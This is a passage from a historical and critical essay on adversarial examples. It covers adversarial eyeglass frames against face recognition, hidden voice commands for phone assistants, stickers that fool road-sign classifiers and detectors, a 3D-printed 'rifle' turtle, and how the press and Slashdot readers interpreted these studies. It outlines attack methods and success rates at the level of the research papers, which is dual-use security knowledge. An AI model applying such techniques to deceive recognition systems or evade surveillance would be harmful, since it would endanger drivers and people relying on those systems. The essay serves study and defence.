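Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, made the spectacle frames. They presented *Accessorize to a Crime* at a security conference in Vienna in October 2016, having submitted it before Kurakin and colleagues published their work. They considered wearers who want the system to mistake them for anyone else ("dodging") or for a particular person ("impersonation").

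Kurakin and colleagues had changed every pixel slightly, while Sharif and colleagues could change only the pixels on the eyeglass frames, though by any amount. They also adapted the pattern to the printer by penalising colours it could not reproduce.

The targets were versions of a face-recognition network that other researchers had trained on about 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities. Dodging can be tested only if the network can recognize the wearer, so the team kept most of the original network and trained new final layers on about 40 pictures of each person. One version distinguished ten people, five of them celebrities and five from the laboratory, and the other distinguished 143, of whom 140 were celebrities. On pictures held back from training, the ten-person version was right 97.43% of the time and the 143-person version 96.75%.

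The first three members of the team wore the frames. All three succeeded in at least 80% of their dodging attempts. The results for impersonation varied more:

- A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time.
- A South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man 88% of the time.
- A Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen 16.13% of the time.

These results come from three wearers, who knew the weights of networks they had partly trained themselves. The team chose the people to impersonate at random, which makes the 16% relevant to an attacker who wants to unlock one person's phone and can't choose an easier face. The paper also describes an impersonation attack on a commercial face-recognition system without knowledge of its internals, and a way to stop a common face detector from finding a face. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World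 Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, pointed out that pose, distance and lighting varied little in the spectacle tests.

Sharif and colleagues noted that an attacker can evade a bank's cameras with enough make-up, but will then attract the attention of people, including the police. They wanted a disguise that a guard would not notice or would take for something natural, and that would let the wearer claim the system had made an error. They also mentioned people with harmless motives, such as shoppers who do not want shops to track them by their faces.

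### Commands hidden in noise

Voice assistants take instructions from anyone within earshot. A stranger who says "OK Google" near someone's phone can activate it, but the owner will hear the command and can cancel it. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Georgetown University asked whether an attacker could make commands that a phone would follow but its owner would not understand.

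Their black-box attack built on earlier work by Vaidya and others. Speech recognisers usually reduce a recording to a short list of its dominant frequencies in each slice of about 20 milliseconds. The attacker reduces an ordinary spoken command in a similar way and turns the result back into sound, which removes much of what helps people to understand speech but has little effect on the recogniser. The attacker restores some detail if the phone does not recognise the new sound, and removes more if people can still understand it. The attacker can do this in advance, without the victim's knowledge.

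The team played three commands through loudspeakers in a conference room of about 12 by 6 metres, with two phones running Google's speech recognition about three metres away. Other loudspeakers played background noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall, at about 15 decibels below the commands. Paid online participants wrote down what they heard in the recordings, which they could replay as often as they liked.

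| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked as an attacker would want. The phones recognised it almost every time, and most people did not. The phones often missed the obfuscated "Call 911", which nearly everyone understood. Each result for the phones comes from 40 attempts. The phones recognised nothing from more than 3.5 metres away, so an attacker would need a loudspeaker close by or a video playing on a nearby device. In *Fooling the machine*, Carlini had put the success rate above 90% for Google Now, Siri and an open-source recogniser. In the published tests in a noisy room, Google's system recognised only one of the three commands that often.

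The team also designed a white-box attack using full knowledge of an open-source recogniser. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) reports that these clips sounded more like white noise, and that none of the volunteers recovered even half of the words. Nextgov's reporters also used their laptops to play recordings of the hidden commands for Google's assistant to a phone. "OK Google" worked better than the rest, while the phone transcribed "What is my current location" as anything from "rate my current location" to "Frank Ocean". The reporters suspected that playing YouTube recordings through laptops had degraded the sound, a problem that an attacker hiding commands in an online video would also have.

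Hidden commands are closer to fooling images than to the altered photographs of 2013, because the sound means little or nothing to a person. Kurakin and colleagues made this distinction, and wrote that a true adversarial example for speech would be a recording that seems harmless, such as a song, but in which a recogniser would detect commands.

### Visible changes

The photographs of 2013 were surprising because people could not see what had changed. The physical-world attacks were mostly easier to notice. The printed pictures that survived best had the coarsest changes, which Kuper thought a suspicious person might notice. The spectacle frames were visible on the wearer's face, and the voice commands were audible as noise.

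Eykholt and colleagues explain that a very small change may be too faint for the camera to register, so the sensor also limits how well an attacker can hide a change. Bishop had made almost the same point. Attackers responded by making larger changes that look innocent, which Sharif and colleagues called "inconspicuous".

In December 2017, researchers at Google designed a round patch, resembling a psychedelic toaster, that makes a classifier label a banana "toaster" when someone places the patch nearby. One of them, Tom Brown, explained in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* that the patch worked best when it was very conspicuous. Anish Athalye, a graduate student at MIT, objected in the same article that people would see a psychedelic road sign and report it. He said a sign that looks normal to people but not to a car would be far more frightening.

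These attacks therefore support a different claim from the one in the 2013 paper. They show that someone can mislead a system through its camera or microphone with something people notice but do not recognise as an attack. That is enough to support treating adversarial examples as a security threat, but it is weaker evidence that networks perceive things differently from people. When a large patch covers part of a scene, the person and the network both see a changed picture, so it is less surprising that the network gives a new answer.

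### The dispute over road signs

A camera on a car sees a sign from many distances and angles within a few seconds, and no test in 2016 had imitated this. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois tried to do so in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They tested YOLO, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a whole scene. They used three known methods to alter 100 pictures of stop signs so that the detector would miss them. They allowed large changes, up to a fifth of the range from black to white for the fast method. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this corresponded to seeing a real sign from several metres away.

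At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with the basic iterative method. At a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration had almost no effect. The second comparison includes few detectable signs, because the detector found only 28 of the 100 before they were altered. It still found about 86% of those 28 afterwards.

Distance did not always weaken the attack. The team also altered signs with the fast method, which made coarser changes, to mislead a separate sign classifier. At half a metre, the detector found 47% of these signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, it found 7% and 30%. Lu and colleagues concluded that each alteration works best at a particular distance. Coarse patterns survived where fine ones disappeared, as in the office printer test.

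In a road test, the team fixed large prints over a real stop sign and drove toward it with a windscreen camera capturing two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Otherwise it did about as well on the altered prints as on unaltered ones. The researchers argued that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would rarely go wrong.

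Lu and colleagues were more cautious in the paper's text than in its title. The attacks they used had not been designed to work at several distances, and they admitted that their method of attacking the detector wasted effort on irrelevant parts of its output. They left open whether someone could make a sign that misleads a network from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". This returned to the view that adversarial examples were an artifact, with a car's movement in place of the cropping and compression used in earlier laboratory tests.

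#### Optimising over many viewpoints

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, which OpenAI published on 17 July. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, and showed a picture of a cat that a network labelled "desktop computer" until a zoom of 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". But he then made altered pictures of the cat that kept their wrong label across a range of sizes and rotations.

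Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe the method in full. It looks for an altered picture x′ that does well on average over many ways of viewing it:

> maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is one way the camera might see the picture, for example rotated, smaller or darker, and T is the set of all of them. P is the probability that the network gives to y. The function d measures how different the altered and original pictures look under t, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the solution. E is the average over T. At each step the program draws new examples of t at random and changes the picture slightly to improve the result for them.

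The team altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random wrong label as its target, and simulated 1,000 random views of each altered picture. On average, the network gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. The researchers then calculated a colour pattern for the surface of a model turtle, allowing for 3D-printing errors, lighting and camera noise, and printed the turtle in full colour. They photographed it from 100 viewpoints, and Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in only 2. A baseball that they wanted the network to label "espresso" got that label in 59 photographs out of 100 and the right one in 10.

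The turtle shows that the effect can survive a change of viewpoint, though only for a classifier whose weights the team knew and in photographs where the object was the main subject. A picture or object that must work from more viewpoints generally needs a larger change. Lu and colleagues noted that Athalye's cat looked only slightly blurred when it had to work at many sizes, but had obvious marks of tampering once it also had to work at many angles.

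The paper claims to demonstrate "conclusively" that adversarial examples are a practical concern for real systems, but tests on two objects and one public classifier do not support so strong a claim. In *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, MIT's computer-science laboratory, CSAIL, says that the turtle is misclassified from every angle, which the team's own figures contradict. In the same article, the researchers stressed that they had no evidence of anyone using such objects, that 3D printing is slow and expensive, and that airport scanners detect bombs with X-rays, not by colour.

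#### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues, a group from several American universities, attacked road signs. Their method also averages over many viewpoints, but it uses both simulated changes and real photographs of signs from different distances and angles. The team altered only a few areas of each sign and shaped them to look like graffiti or abstract art, assuming that drivers ignore both.

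The team stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. In a stationary test at 15 combinations of distance and angle, stickers in the style of abstract art succeeded every time, and stickers that imitated graffiti succeeded two thirds of the time. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label was between 37% and 79%. For a moving test, the researchers drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, filming with a phone. They classified every tenth frame and got the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of them.

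The researchers had trained the classifier themselves on 17 kinds of American sign, and it classified 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They also cut the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. With partly random crops, the share of frames given the chosen label fell to about 70%, although the classifier was wrong on about 90% of them overall.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected to testing on hand-cropped frames. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign before it can read it, and detectors rarely place their boxes exactly. Neatly cropping the sign by hand and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The classifier's input was also only 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which a few altered pixels have more effect. Lu and colleagues ran two standard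 detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on photographs and videos of the stickered signs that the other team had shared. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues considered the differences too small to justify statistical tests and gave no detection rates.

Lu and colleagues' criticism of the cropping is sound, and it also applies to the QR codes in the test by Kurakin and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' test with the detectors shows less, because the stickers had been designed against a classifier. It measured whether the stickers transferred to a detector, not whether someone could design stickers against one, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet done so.

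In December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied their sticker attack to object detectors in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. They designed new stickers against YOLO, this time also simulating changes in where the sign appears in the scene. In a short video, YOLO recognised the stop sign only when the camera was close, which the researchers thought would be too late for a car to brake. The same stickers misled Faster R-CNN in many frames, although the researchers had designed them without knowing its weights. The note gives no success rates.

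*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that YOLO missed a stop sign with two rectangular stickers on it in 85.0% of 247 frames indoors and 63.5% of 230 frames outdoors. With a full-size printed poster over the sign, the rates were 85.6% and 72.5%. Another sticker made the detector report stop signs that were not there. By the summer of 2018, the strongest form of the objection by Lu and colleagues no longer held, though the success rates were lower outdoors.

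A car may stop even if its network misses the sign in some frames. If the car takes a majority vote across frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, missing 63.5% of them could hide the sign, but only if the misses come early enough in the approach. In both teams' road tests, a person drove the car and the researchers recorded only the network's output.

Bishop's question about access also applies to attacks through the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed that an attacker put a translucent dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering every sign he wants the system to misread. This requires access to the car, and anyone with that access could more simply damage the camera, though the owner might notice.

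## News reports and readers' comments, 2014–2016

Driverless cars came up in discussions of adversarial examples in 2014, three years before researchers drove a camera past an altered stop sign. On 27 May, mikejuk (2014), in *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, summarised Szegedy's paper for Slashdot, a technology news site where readers submit and discuss stories. It condensed an article from the programming website I Programmer. It might not matter if a network mistakes a cat for a dog, mikejuk wrote, but a driverless car might mistake a pedestrian in front of it for a clear road.

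Two more pieces followed in June. Bi, the student who wrote for KDnuggets, imagined the same blind spots in criminal detection, security devices and banking. A writer at Vice said that probably every neural network that recognises images has a "design flaw". The June date for this article comes from a Slashdot reader. The writer pointed to work at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, on identifying people and objects in pictures from devices confiscated on the battlefield. In the article's worst case, the system mistakes a person for a building to be bombed.

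All three writers feared an accident, and none mentioned anyone who would alter a picture to profit from the mistake. Their fear does not fit the experiment they were describing, because the perturbations of 2013 came from a deliberate search, and rain or a speckled camera image would not reproduce their effect. A car's network might well miss a pedestrian, but that would be the ordinary kind of error that even the best networks of the time often made on unaltered photographs.

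The Vice article shows how a reader could come to expect accidents. The 2013 paper compares adversarial examples to the rational numbers because they are improbable yet close to nearly every picture. The Vice writer took this to mean that they are improbable in test data but "very dense" in the wild. On that reading, a camera on the street would encounter them constantly. The paper doesn't distinguish test data from the outside world in this way, and adversarial examples are improbable in both.

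The three pieces also treat transfer as a sign that the flaw is deep. Mikejuk found it "even more shocking" than the blind spots and wrote of "some sort of universality", Bi called the examples "somewhat universal", and the Vice writer thought them likely universal. One Slashdot reader went further and took this to mean that all neural networks make the same mistakes, whatever their training data. Szegedy and colleagues had measured far lower rates of transfer than that would imply. Nobody in these pieces concluded that transfer would let an attacker work without the target's weights, as Goodfellow and Karpathy did the next year.

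The pieces come closest to the view that networks do not see as people do, but two of them leave the question open. Mikejuk asked whether the human brain has similar built-in errors and, if not, how it differs from the networks that imitate it. Bi asked the same question and found the possibility scary. The Vice writer was more certain that the human mind is different and more intricate, and concluded that readers should not believe the hype about artificial brains.

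### Slashdot readers discuss the blind spots

The story drew 230 comments on Slashdot. Many readers replied that people make mistakes too. One described mistaking a paper bag for a dog out of the corner of his eye, and argued that a brain that mistakes rustling bushes for a tiger is erring on the safe side. He also thought people forgive a human operator for mishearing them much sooner than they forgive an automated telephone line. Another reader answered that people misjudge things in storms or noisy rooms, but that they would be surprised if a system recognised one child and took a similar-looking child for a washing machine. This is a good reply, because the 2013 finding concerns clear pictures that people find easy.

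One commenter argued that the altered picture and the original did differ, so people who saw them as identical were also in error. Another commenter suggested in reply that people may have a better threshold for "same enough", perhaps one that evolution has favoured.

Readers in the thread most often suggested a remedy based on human vision. Several wrote that people's eyes and heads move constantly, so a person who misidentifies something gets a slightly different view milliseconds later and corrects the mistake. They argued that a car's camera would do the same. Others objected that optical illusions persist however much the viewer's eyes move, and that people easily recognise cats in still photographs.

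Tests by Lu and colleagues in 2017 gave the camera argument some support, since their detector recognised most altered signs as the car approached. Athalye's turtle then showed that an attacker who plans for many viewpoints can overcome much of this protection. The readers' remedy is reasonable for the unlucky single frames they had in mind, but it works less well against an attacker who has prepared for it.

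Other remedies in the thread would have done less than their authors hoped:

- One reader proposed adding noise to the picture and averaging the results, since the correctly classified neighbours would outvote the misclassified one. Tabacof and Valle later found that adversarial images mostly keep their wrong labels under mild noise.
- Another proposed a vote among several machine-learning methods, provided that most of them have different blind spots. Researchers later found that adversarial examples transfer even between neural networks and older methods, so that condition is hard to meet.

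Readers with a mathematical background were less surprised. One called the paper a nice piece of work but saw nothing very surprising in showing that "non-linear classifiers behave non-linearly". He found the result almost a relief, because people who worked with neural networks had long suspected something like it. He wanted to know how large and dense the blind spots were. If they were small and scattered, a program that assumes an object's label stays the same from one moment to the next could smooth over them, and they would have little practical effect.

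This reader interprets the images as an artifact, subject to a condition that experimenters could test. By December, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that the networks misclassified continuous regions of inputs, not just the scattered points he had hoped for. They also attributed the errors to the networks' near-linear behaviour, the opposite of his explanation.

Another reader cited the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which gives formal grounds for expecting a trained classifier to do well on new data. The theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source. The reader wrote that the researchers had broken this assumption by choosing their test pictures "adversarially", so the weakness was in some ways unsurprising. Shalizi made much the same point to his reading group six months later.

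A third suggested that the problem was in the data. He compared it to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films, in which the usual methods did poorly on a few films such as *Napoleon Dynamite*. But ratings for those films were hard to predict from the start, whereas the networks had classified the 2013 pictures correctly before anyone altered them.

Readers disagreed even about whether the images were deliberate. One wrote that optical illusions are intentional because someone designs them to fool the eye, while the network "is being fooled by regular stuff, i.e. not intentional". Another reader, who quoted the paper at length, pointed out that the researchers had designed an algorithm to generate images on which the network failed. He was interested in using these images as extra training material. In the comments displayed on the archived page, no one suggests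 that someone with worse intentions could run the same algorithm.

The driverless car was also a doubtful example in 2014. Two readers wrote that Google's cars did not use neural networks. One of them had taken a course on programming robotic cars from Sebastian Thrun, whom he called the driving force behind the Google project. As he understood it, a laser scanner detected obstacles, and fixed rules made the car avoid them or brake. These are readers' claims about an unpublished design, but no commenter offered evidence against them.

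### Fooling images in the winter of 2014–2015

In December the press picked up a second story, the fooling images of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, and most writers compared machine vision with human vision. *Bad news, future* (2014), which a blogger reposted on 13 December, begins with the idea that people trust computers because they seem infallible, then reports that an optical illusion can trick even the most advanced vision systems. *“Smart” Software Can Be Tricked into Seeing What Isn’t There* (2014), apparently from MIT Technology Review, presents the images as a way to learn how real brains differ from simulated neurons.

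The first article's word "illusion" suggests that machines have a human weakness, while the second uses the same pictures as evidence that machines work differently from people.

On 17 December, the user anguyen8 posted about the study on Slashdot under the title *Research Highlights How AI Sees and How It Knows What It's Looking At*. The user name suggests that this was the study's first author, Anh Nguyen. The summary reads, "But do they see the same way we do? Nope." Its main example is television static that a network labels a school bus with 99.99% confidence.

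#### Two kinds of image in one story

Several Slashdot readers mistook the fooling images for the altered photographs discussed in May. One titled his comment "This is old news" and linked to the Vice article and Szegedy's paper. Another recalled the earlier discussion and complained that "time and again" researchers claimed to have found a deep flaw by giving a network a single unvarying image.

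The confusion matters because the two kinds of image suggest different dangers. A person has no reason to suspect an altered photograph, but anyone can see that static is not a school bus, so the owner of a system might notice an attack with static. Accidents are easier to imagine with fooling images. The patterned ones showed that a network may need little more than yellow and black stripes to classify an image as a school bus, and such stripes occur in the world without anyone planning an attack. The first joke in the thread was about a driverless car that crashes after mistaking a bee three inches from the camera for a school bus. This is a better example of an accident than the pedestrian in May, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test images of bees.

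The comparison with ordinary vision also gave some readers a reason to doubt the study. One wrote that he could clearly see the gorilla and the backpack in the images with those labels, and another thought he had half seen a peacock. Someone asked the second reader whether he had seen the peacock before reading the label. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly be asked the same question, because they had relied on their own judgement that people would not recognise the pictures without the labels.

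#### Readers who accused the researchers of cheating

Some readers in this thread also saw the images as an artifact. One complained that the researchers "basically cheated" by shaping their images to one fixed network. He compared the study to finding that a fixed pattern of answers passes this year's college entrance test and then declaring all standardised tests easy to fake. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that a different network trained on the same pictures would not make the same mistakes. Three days earlier, Mirror Image had dismissed both kinds of image as harmless in practice.

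Szegedy and colleagues had already found that altered pictures that fool one network can also fool others, but this reader was writing about fooling images, and that finding doesn't establish whether those transfer too. Another reader answered that the researchers had set out to fool the network, and that a claim of nearly human performance deserved this kind of test.

One commenter wrote that the networks made these errors because they had learned only to tell the categories on their list apart, so they had to assign one to any input, including random dots. Others doubted that the makers of AlexNet could have made so basic a mistake, and argued that a network that gives a confidence score must be able to indicate when an input fits no category. The first commenter was right about AlexNet's design, which had 1,000 categories and none for "something else". Its confidence scores compared these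 categories only with one another.

The readers discussed cars again, and someone again pointed out that Google's car measured its surroundings with a laser. Another reader said the laser cost $70,000 and thought it might be better to start with a $100 camera and a $1,000 computer running a neural network. If carmakers agreed with him, they would leave out the laser that reassured the other readers because it cost too much.

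Only one commenter mentioned surveillance, wondering whether the same evolutionary search would work on networks that profile people from their browsing habits, message keywords and movements. He asked what a "white noise terrorist" would look like, apparently meaning a pattern of behaviour that is meaningless to a person but that such a network would confidently flag. He was worried about what these systems might conclude about people, and did not describe a terrorist trying to evade them.

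### Talk of misuse before anyone had tested it

Clune's remark to Wired about face recognition had touched on security, but the clearest move in that direction in the press began with university publicity. Cornell University, where Yosinski was a graduate student, announced the fooling-image study on 23 March 2015 in *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (Steele, 2015).

Yosinski told Steele that the results mattered because they showed how far people could fool vision systems, which had "security implications in many areas", and because they gave researchers a tool for finding out what a network has learned. Only the first reason appeared in the headline. Yosinski suggested that malicious web pages might use fake images to mislead image searches or get past "safe search" filters, and that a face-recognition system might accept an abstract image as an authorised visitor.

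Steele also quoted Fred Schneider, a computer-security specialist at Cornell, who said "malfeasants" could make automated systems give carefully prepared wrong answers. He said an advertiser might use neural networks to choose which ad to show someone on Facebook, and an intelligence agency might use them to decide whether an activity is suspicious.

Schneider inaccurately described the result as a way to make a system learn something untrue. Nguyen and colleagues did not change the network's weights, but searched for images that it already labelled wrongly. Corrupting the training data can teach a network something untrue, but that is a different kind of attack. Steele overstated the results when he wrote that the mutations eventually produced images that the network recognised with over 99% confidence. The typical confidence for ImageNet was lower, and for images of static it was far lower.

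Two days later, Hill (2015) retold the news in Security Today, a trade publication. In her version, the researchers began training a computer on an image and gradually mixed in mutated views until a person could no longer recognise the original, while the computer still did so with over 99% accuracy. The actual search began with random images and involved no original. Hill had in effect combined the two kinds of study, with a real picture at the start, as in 2013, and nonsense at the end. Taken literally, her version describes a computer that sees better than people do. She nevertheless repeated Schneider's point about false learning and Yosinski's list of dangers, so readers in the security trade would have received the right warning but a wrong account of the experiment.

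Other writers connected misuse to the difference between human and machine vision. *optical illusions for computers*, a blog post from July 2015, argues that how a computer sees a lion matters even if it reaches the right answer, because understanding how an artificial brain sees could be "a way in" for a hacker. Researchers tended to keep these two readings apart. The argument fits the 2013 search, which relied on the network's own calculations.

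Nautilus' *Artificial intelligence is already weirdly inhuman* quotes the researcher Joseph Modayil, who thinks artificial systems show that intelligence "spans a vast space of possibilities". The article also shows that the fear of accidents persisted. It discusses cars that might mistake school buses for rugby shirts, and one of Google's networks, which had recently labelled people in photographs as gorillas or seals. Nobody had doctored those photographs. The labels were ordinary errors with an offensive result, and they need a different explanation from either kind of trick image.

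### The attacker in the stories of 2016

Popular Science's feature on deceiving machines is built entirely around people who want a machine to give a wrong answer. It begins with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his audience's reactions. The feature uses him as an analogy for a machine that gets the right answer without understanding, to explain why deception works. It then describes driverless cars that detect things that are not there, phones that treat noise as commands, and viruses that get through a firewall.

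Ananthram Swami, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, said that the Army cannot check all its sources of information, such as public sensors, and that an adversary could probably fool it fairly easily. Doug Tygar of Berkeley, who had worked on attacks against machine learning for ten years, said that researchers had applied an old technique to deep networks. The feature also includes doubts, among them Bishop's about driverless cars.

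The feature also reports that the Google team waited two years after discovering the effect to publish it, because it wanted to be sure that the effect was possible and not an anomaly. This agrees with the 2012 e-mail in which Bengio mentioned the finding to Goodfellow. The team, then, had taken the possibility of an artifact seriously before anyone outside could raise it.

The writer exaggerates some of the experiments. People could see the speckles that Papernot and colleagues had added to the images, although a change of "just four percent" sounds imperceptible. The researchers in the black-box study had little control over which wrong label MetaMind's network gave, but the writer claims they could make the machine "see anything they wanted". The writer also presents Goodfellow's experiments with white noise as another way of fooling a network, without explaining how they differ from the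 experiments with altered photographs.

#### One experiment in two versions

That summer Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's printed photographs reached the press. In Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*, the writer warns of hackers in the first paragraph and presents the experiment as a first step in validating real-world attacks, which earlier research had not been able to show with photographs from an ordinary camera. The physical-world demonstration gave the journalist a reason to treat the danger as more real.

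Goodfellow suggested that someone could write a cheque that a person reads as $100 and a cash machine reads as $1,000, make an image rank higher in a search engine, or trick a competitor's automated stock trader into bad decisions. He said he knew of no such attack outside the laboratory. These attackers want money, which makes them more believable than a stranger who wants a car to crash. However, the experiment used printed photographs of ImageNet objects and did not show that any of these frauds would work.

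A writer at Vice covered the same paper as a story about poor photographs, reporting that Google's software failed when researchers gave it grainy, less-than-perfect pictures like those phones take in bad light. Kurakin explained in the article that the noise is a deliberate modification, which might make a network see an elephant as an airplane. The writer still called the noise random and concluded that an unmodified snapshot from a regular camera has the same effect. The team had modified the printed image, not the camera. The article mentions exploitation only in its last line.

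Both writers reported that the software failed up to 97% of the time. Rates that high applied only to pictures the team had selected in advance because their altered files fooled the network, not to randomly chosen ones. The Popular Science writer called the changes invisible to the human eye, then added near the end that the more perceptible ones had worked best.

*Machine Vision's Achilles' Heel Revealed by Google Brain Researchers* (July 2016) opens by calling machine vision "superhuman" and lists driving and security monitoring among the tasks it is changing. The adversarial images therefore appear as the weak spot of an otherwise highly successful technology. The 2014 articles had treated them as a warning against believing too much in artificial brains.

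An article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, introduces the subject through security researchers. It separates attackers who "poison" an algorithm during training from those who trick it afterwards, a distinction that Schneider's remark had blurred. It then describes imperceptible changes that cause an algorithm to classify a school bus as an ostrich, and says that such deceptions often need virtually no knowledge of how the algorithm works. But the ostrich pictures had required full knowledge of the network, and the black-box attacks of 2016 made visible changes, so the article attributed the most alarming feature of one attack to another.

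### The periods compared

The table uses "accident" for harm that nobody intends and "attack" for harm that someone does.

| Date | Writer or outlet | Study covered | Reading | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | mikejuk, Slashdot | Altered photographs, 2013 | Human difference, left as a question | Car takes a pedestrian for clear road (accident) |
| June 2014 | Bi, KDnuggets | Altered photographs, 2013 | General flaw, perhaps shared by brains | Blind spots in criminal detection and banking (accident) |
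| June 2014 | Vice | Altered photographs, 2013 | General flaw; machines unlike minds | Person taken for a building to be bombed (accident) |
| December 2014 | anguyen8, Slashdot | Fooling images | Human difference | None in the summary |
| March 2015 | Steele, Cornell | Fooling images | Security, with human difference | Abstract image admitted as an authorised visitor (attack) |
| March 2015 | Hill, Security Today | Fooling images, garbled | Security | Fake images get past safe-search filters (attack) |
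| July 2015 | *optical illusions for computers* | Fooling images | Human difference as a route to attack | Hacker exploits an automated system (attack) |
| 2015 | Nautilus | Neural networks in general | Human difference | Car mistakes a school bus for a rugby shirt (accident) |
| 2016 | Popular Science | Black-box study and hidden voice commands | Security | Altered stop sign read as a yield sign (attack) |
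| 2016 | Popular Science | Printed photographs | Security | Cheque for $100 read as $1,000 (attack) |
| 2016 | Vice | Printed photographs | General flaw | Unspecified weaknesses "that could be exploited" |

About a dozen English-language texts cannot show what share of the public held each view. The two Slashdot threads record the opinions of people who like to argue about technology, and the site's scoring system determines which comments a visitor sees first. Several of the articles survive partly because bloggers reposted them, which probably favours the more striking stories.

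A single text is enough to show that an idea was in circulation by a given date. In March 2015, Schneider and Yosinski were discussing deliberate misuse with a press officer, and a trade publication passed on their warning within two days. This was eleven months before Papernot and colleagues posted the first black-box attack on a company's service and sixteen months before the demonstration with printed photographs, so the demonstrations of 2016 cannot have started the talk of attackers.

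The papers about attacks may well have made reporters more likely to treat the images as a security threat, but the table cannot separate the papers' influence from that of the researchers who explained them to reporters. Goodfellow, who had argued since early 2015 that attackers were a reason to care, is a source for both Popular Science pieces. Reporters in 2014 were writing about a paper that mentions no attacker, while those in 2016 were mostly writing about papers that begin with one. The exception is Vice's article on the printed photographs, whose writer had a successful phone camera test to report and interviewed one of the researchers by telephone, but still wrote mainly about the quality of the pictures.

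## Experiments comparing people and networks

The researchers who said in 2014 that networks see differently from people had tested only networks. Shalizi and Goodfellow each argued that the two differ, from premises that later experiments could check.

### Two arguments without participants

Shalizi points out in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* that people cannot tell an adversarial example from its original, but a network can. He concludes that the features people use to perceive pictures must be very different from those a network uses.

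The argument assumes that the altered pictures have no effect on people, but nobody had measured this. Someone who only looks at the two pictures side by side could easily miss a weak effect. The argument also assumes that the difference between people and networks arises where the brain recognises objects. If a change is too faint for the eye to detect, it never reaches that stage, and the example is evidence only about eyesight.

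Shalizi asked what adversarial examples for humans would look like, and suggested an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He also suggested that a researcher might evolve images to excite a macaque's face-responsive neurons as strongly as possible, if the monkey tolerated the apparatus for long enough. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment by Yuan and others in 2020. They trained a network to match the responses of a macaque's face cells and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded to the pictures as the network predicted.

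In 2015, Goodfellow used the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to argue that our brains must be different from networks. If brains made the same kind of mistakes, he reasoned, examples made for networks would work on us as optical illusions, and they do not. The argument is attractive because it needs no access to the brain's "weights".

The argument that people would notice an illusion if they shared the networks' weakness treats the brain as another model trained for the same task, and it assumes that transfer is strong enough to notice. Transfer between networks was often weak when the changes were small, as in the 2013 digit tests, so a person whose brain shared some of the weakness might see no obvious illusion. The panda in Goodfellow's article could not have settled the question either, because the published file shows the original picture.

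### Pictures flashed for a fraction of a second

Goodfellow later helped test his premise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make pictures as likely as possible to transfer to people. They altered each photograph against ten ImageNet networks at once, since examples that fool several networks transfer better. They also placed a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. Each colour value changed by up to 32 on the scale of 0 to 255. People could see a change of that size, but with enough time they would generally still name the right animal.

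Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a screen and classified photographs as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, and ten random black-and-white patterns followed to interrupt processing. The short exposure makes people err even on ordinary photographs, so a small additional effect is detectable. It also leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, a kind of feedback the networks in the study lack.

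Any strong pattern might cause errors by spoiling the picture, so as a control the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps the perturbation's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the aligned ones misled those networks on 57% to 89%.

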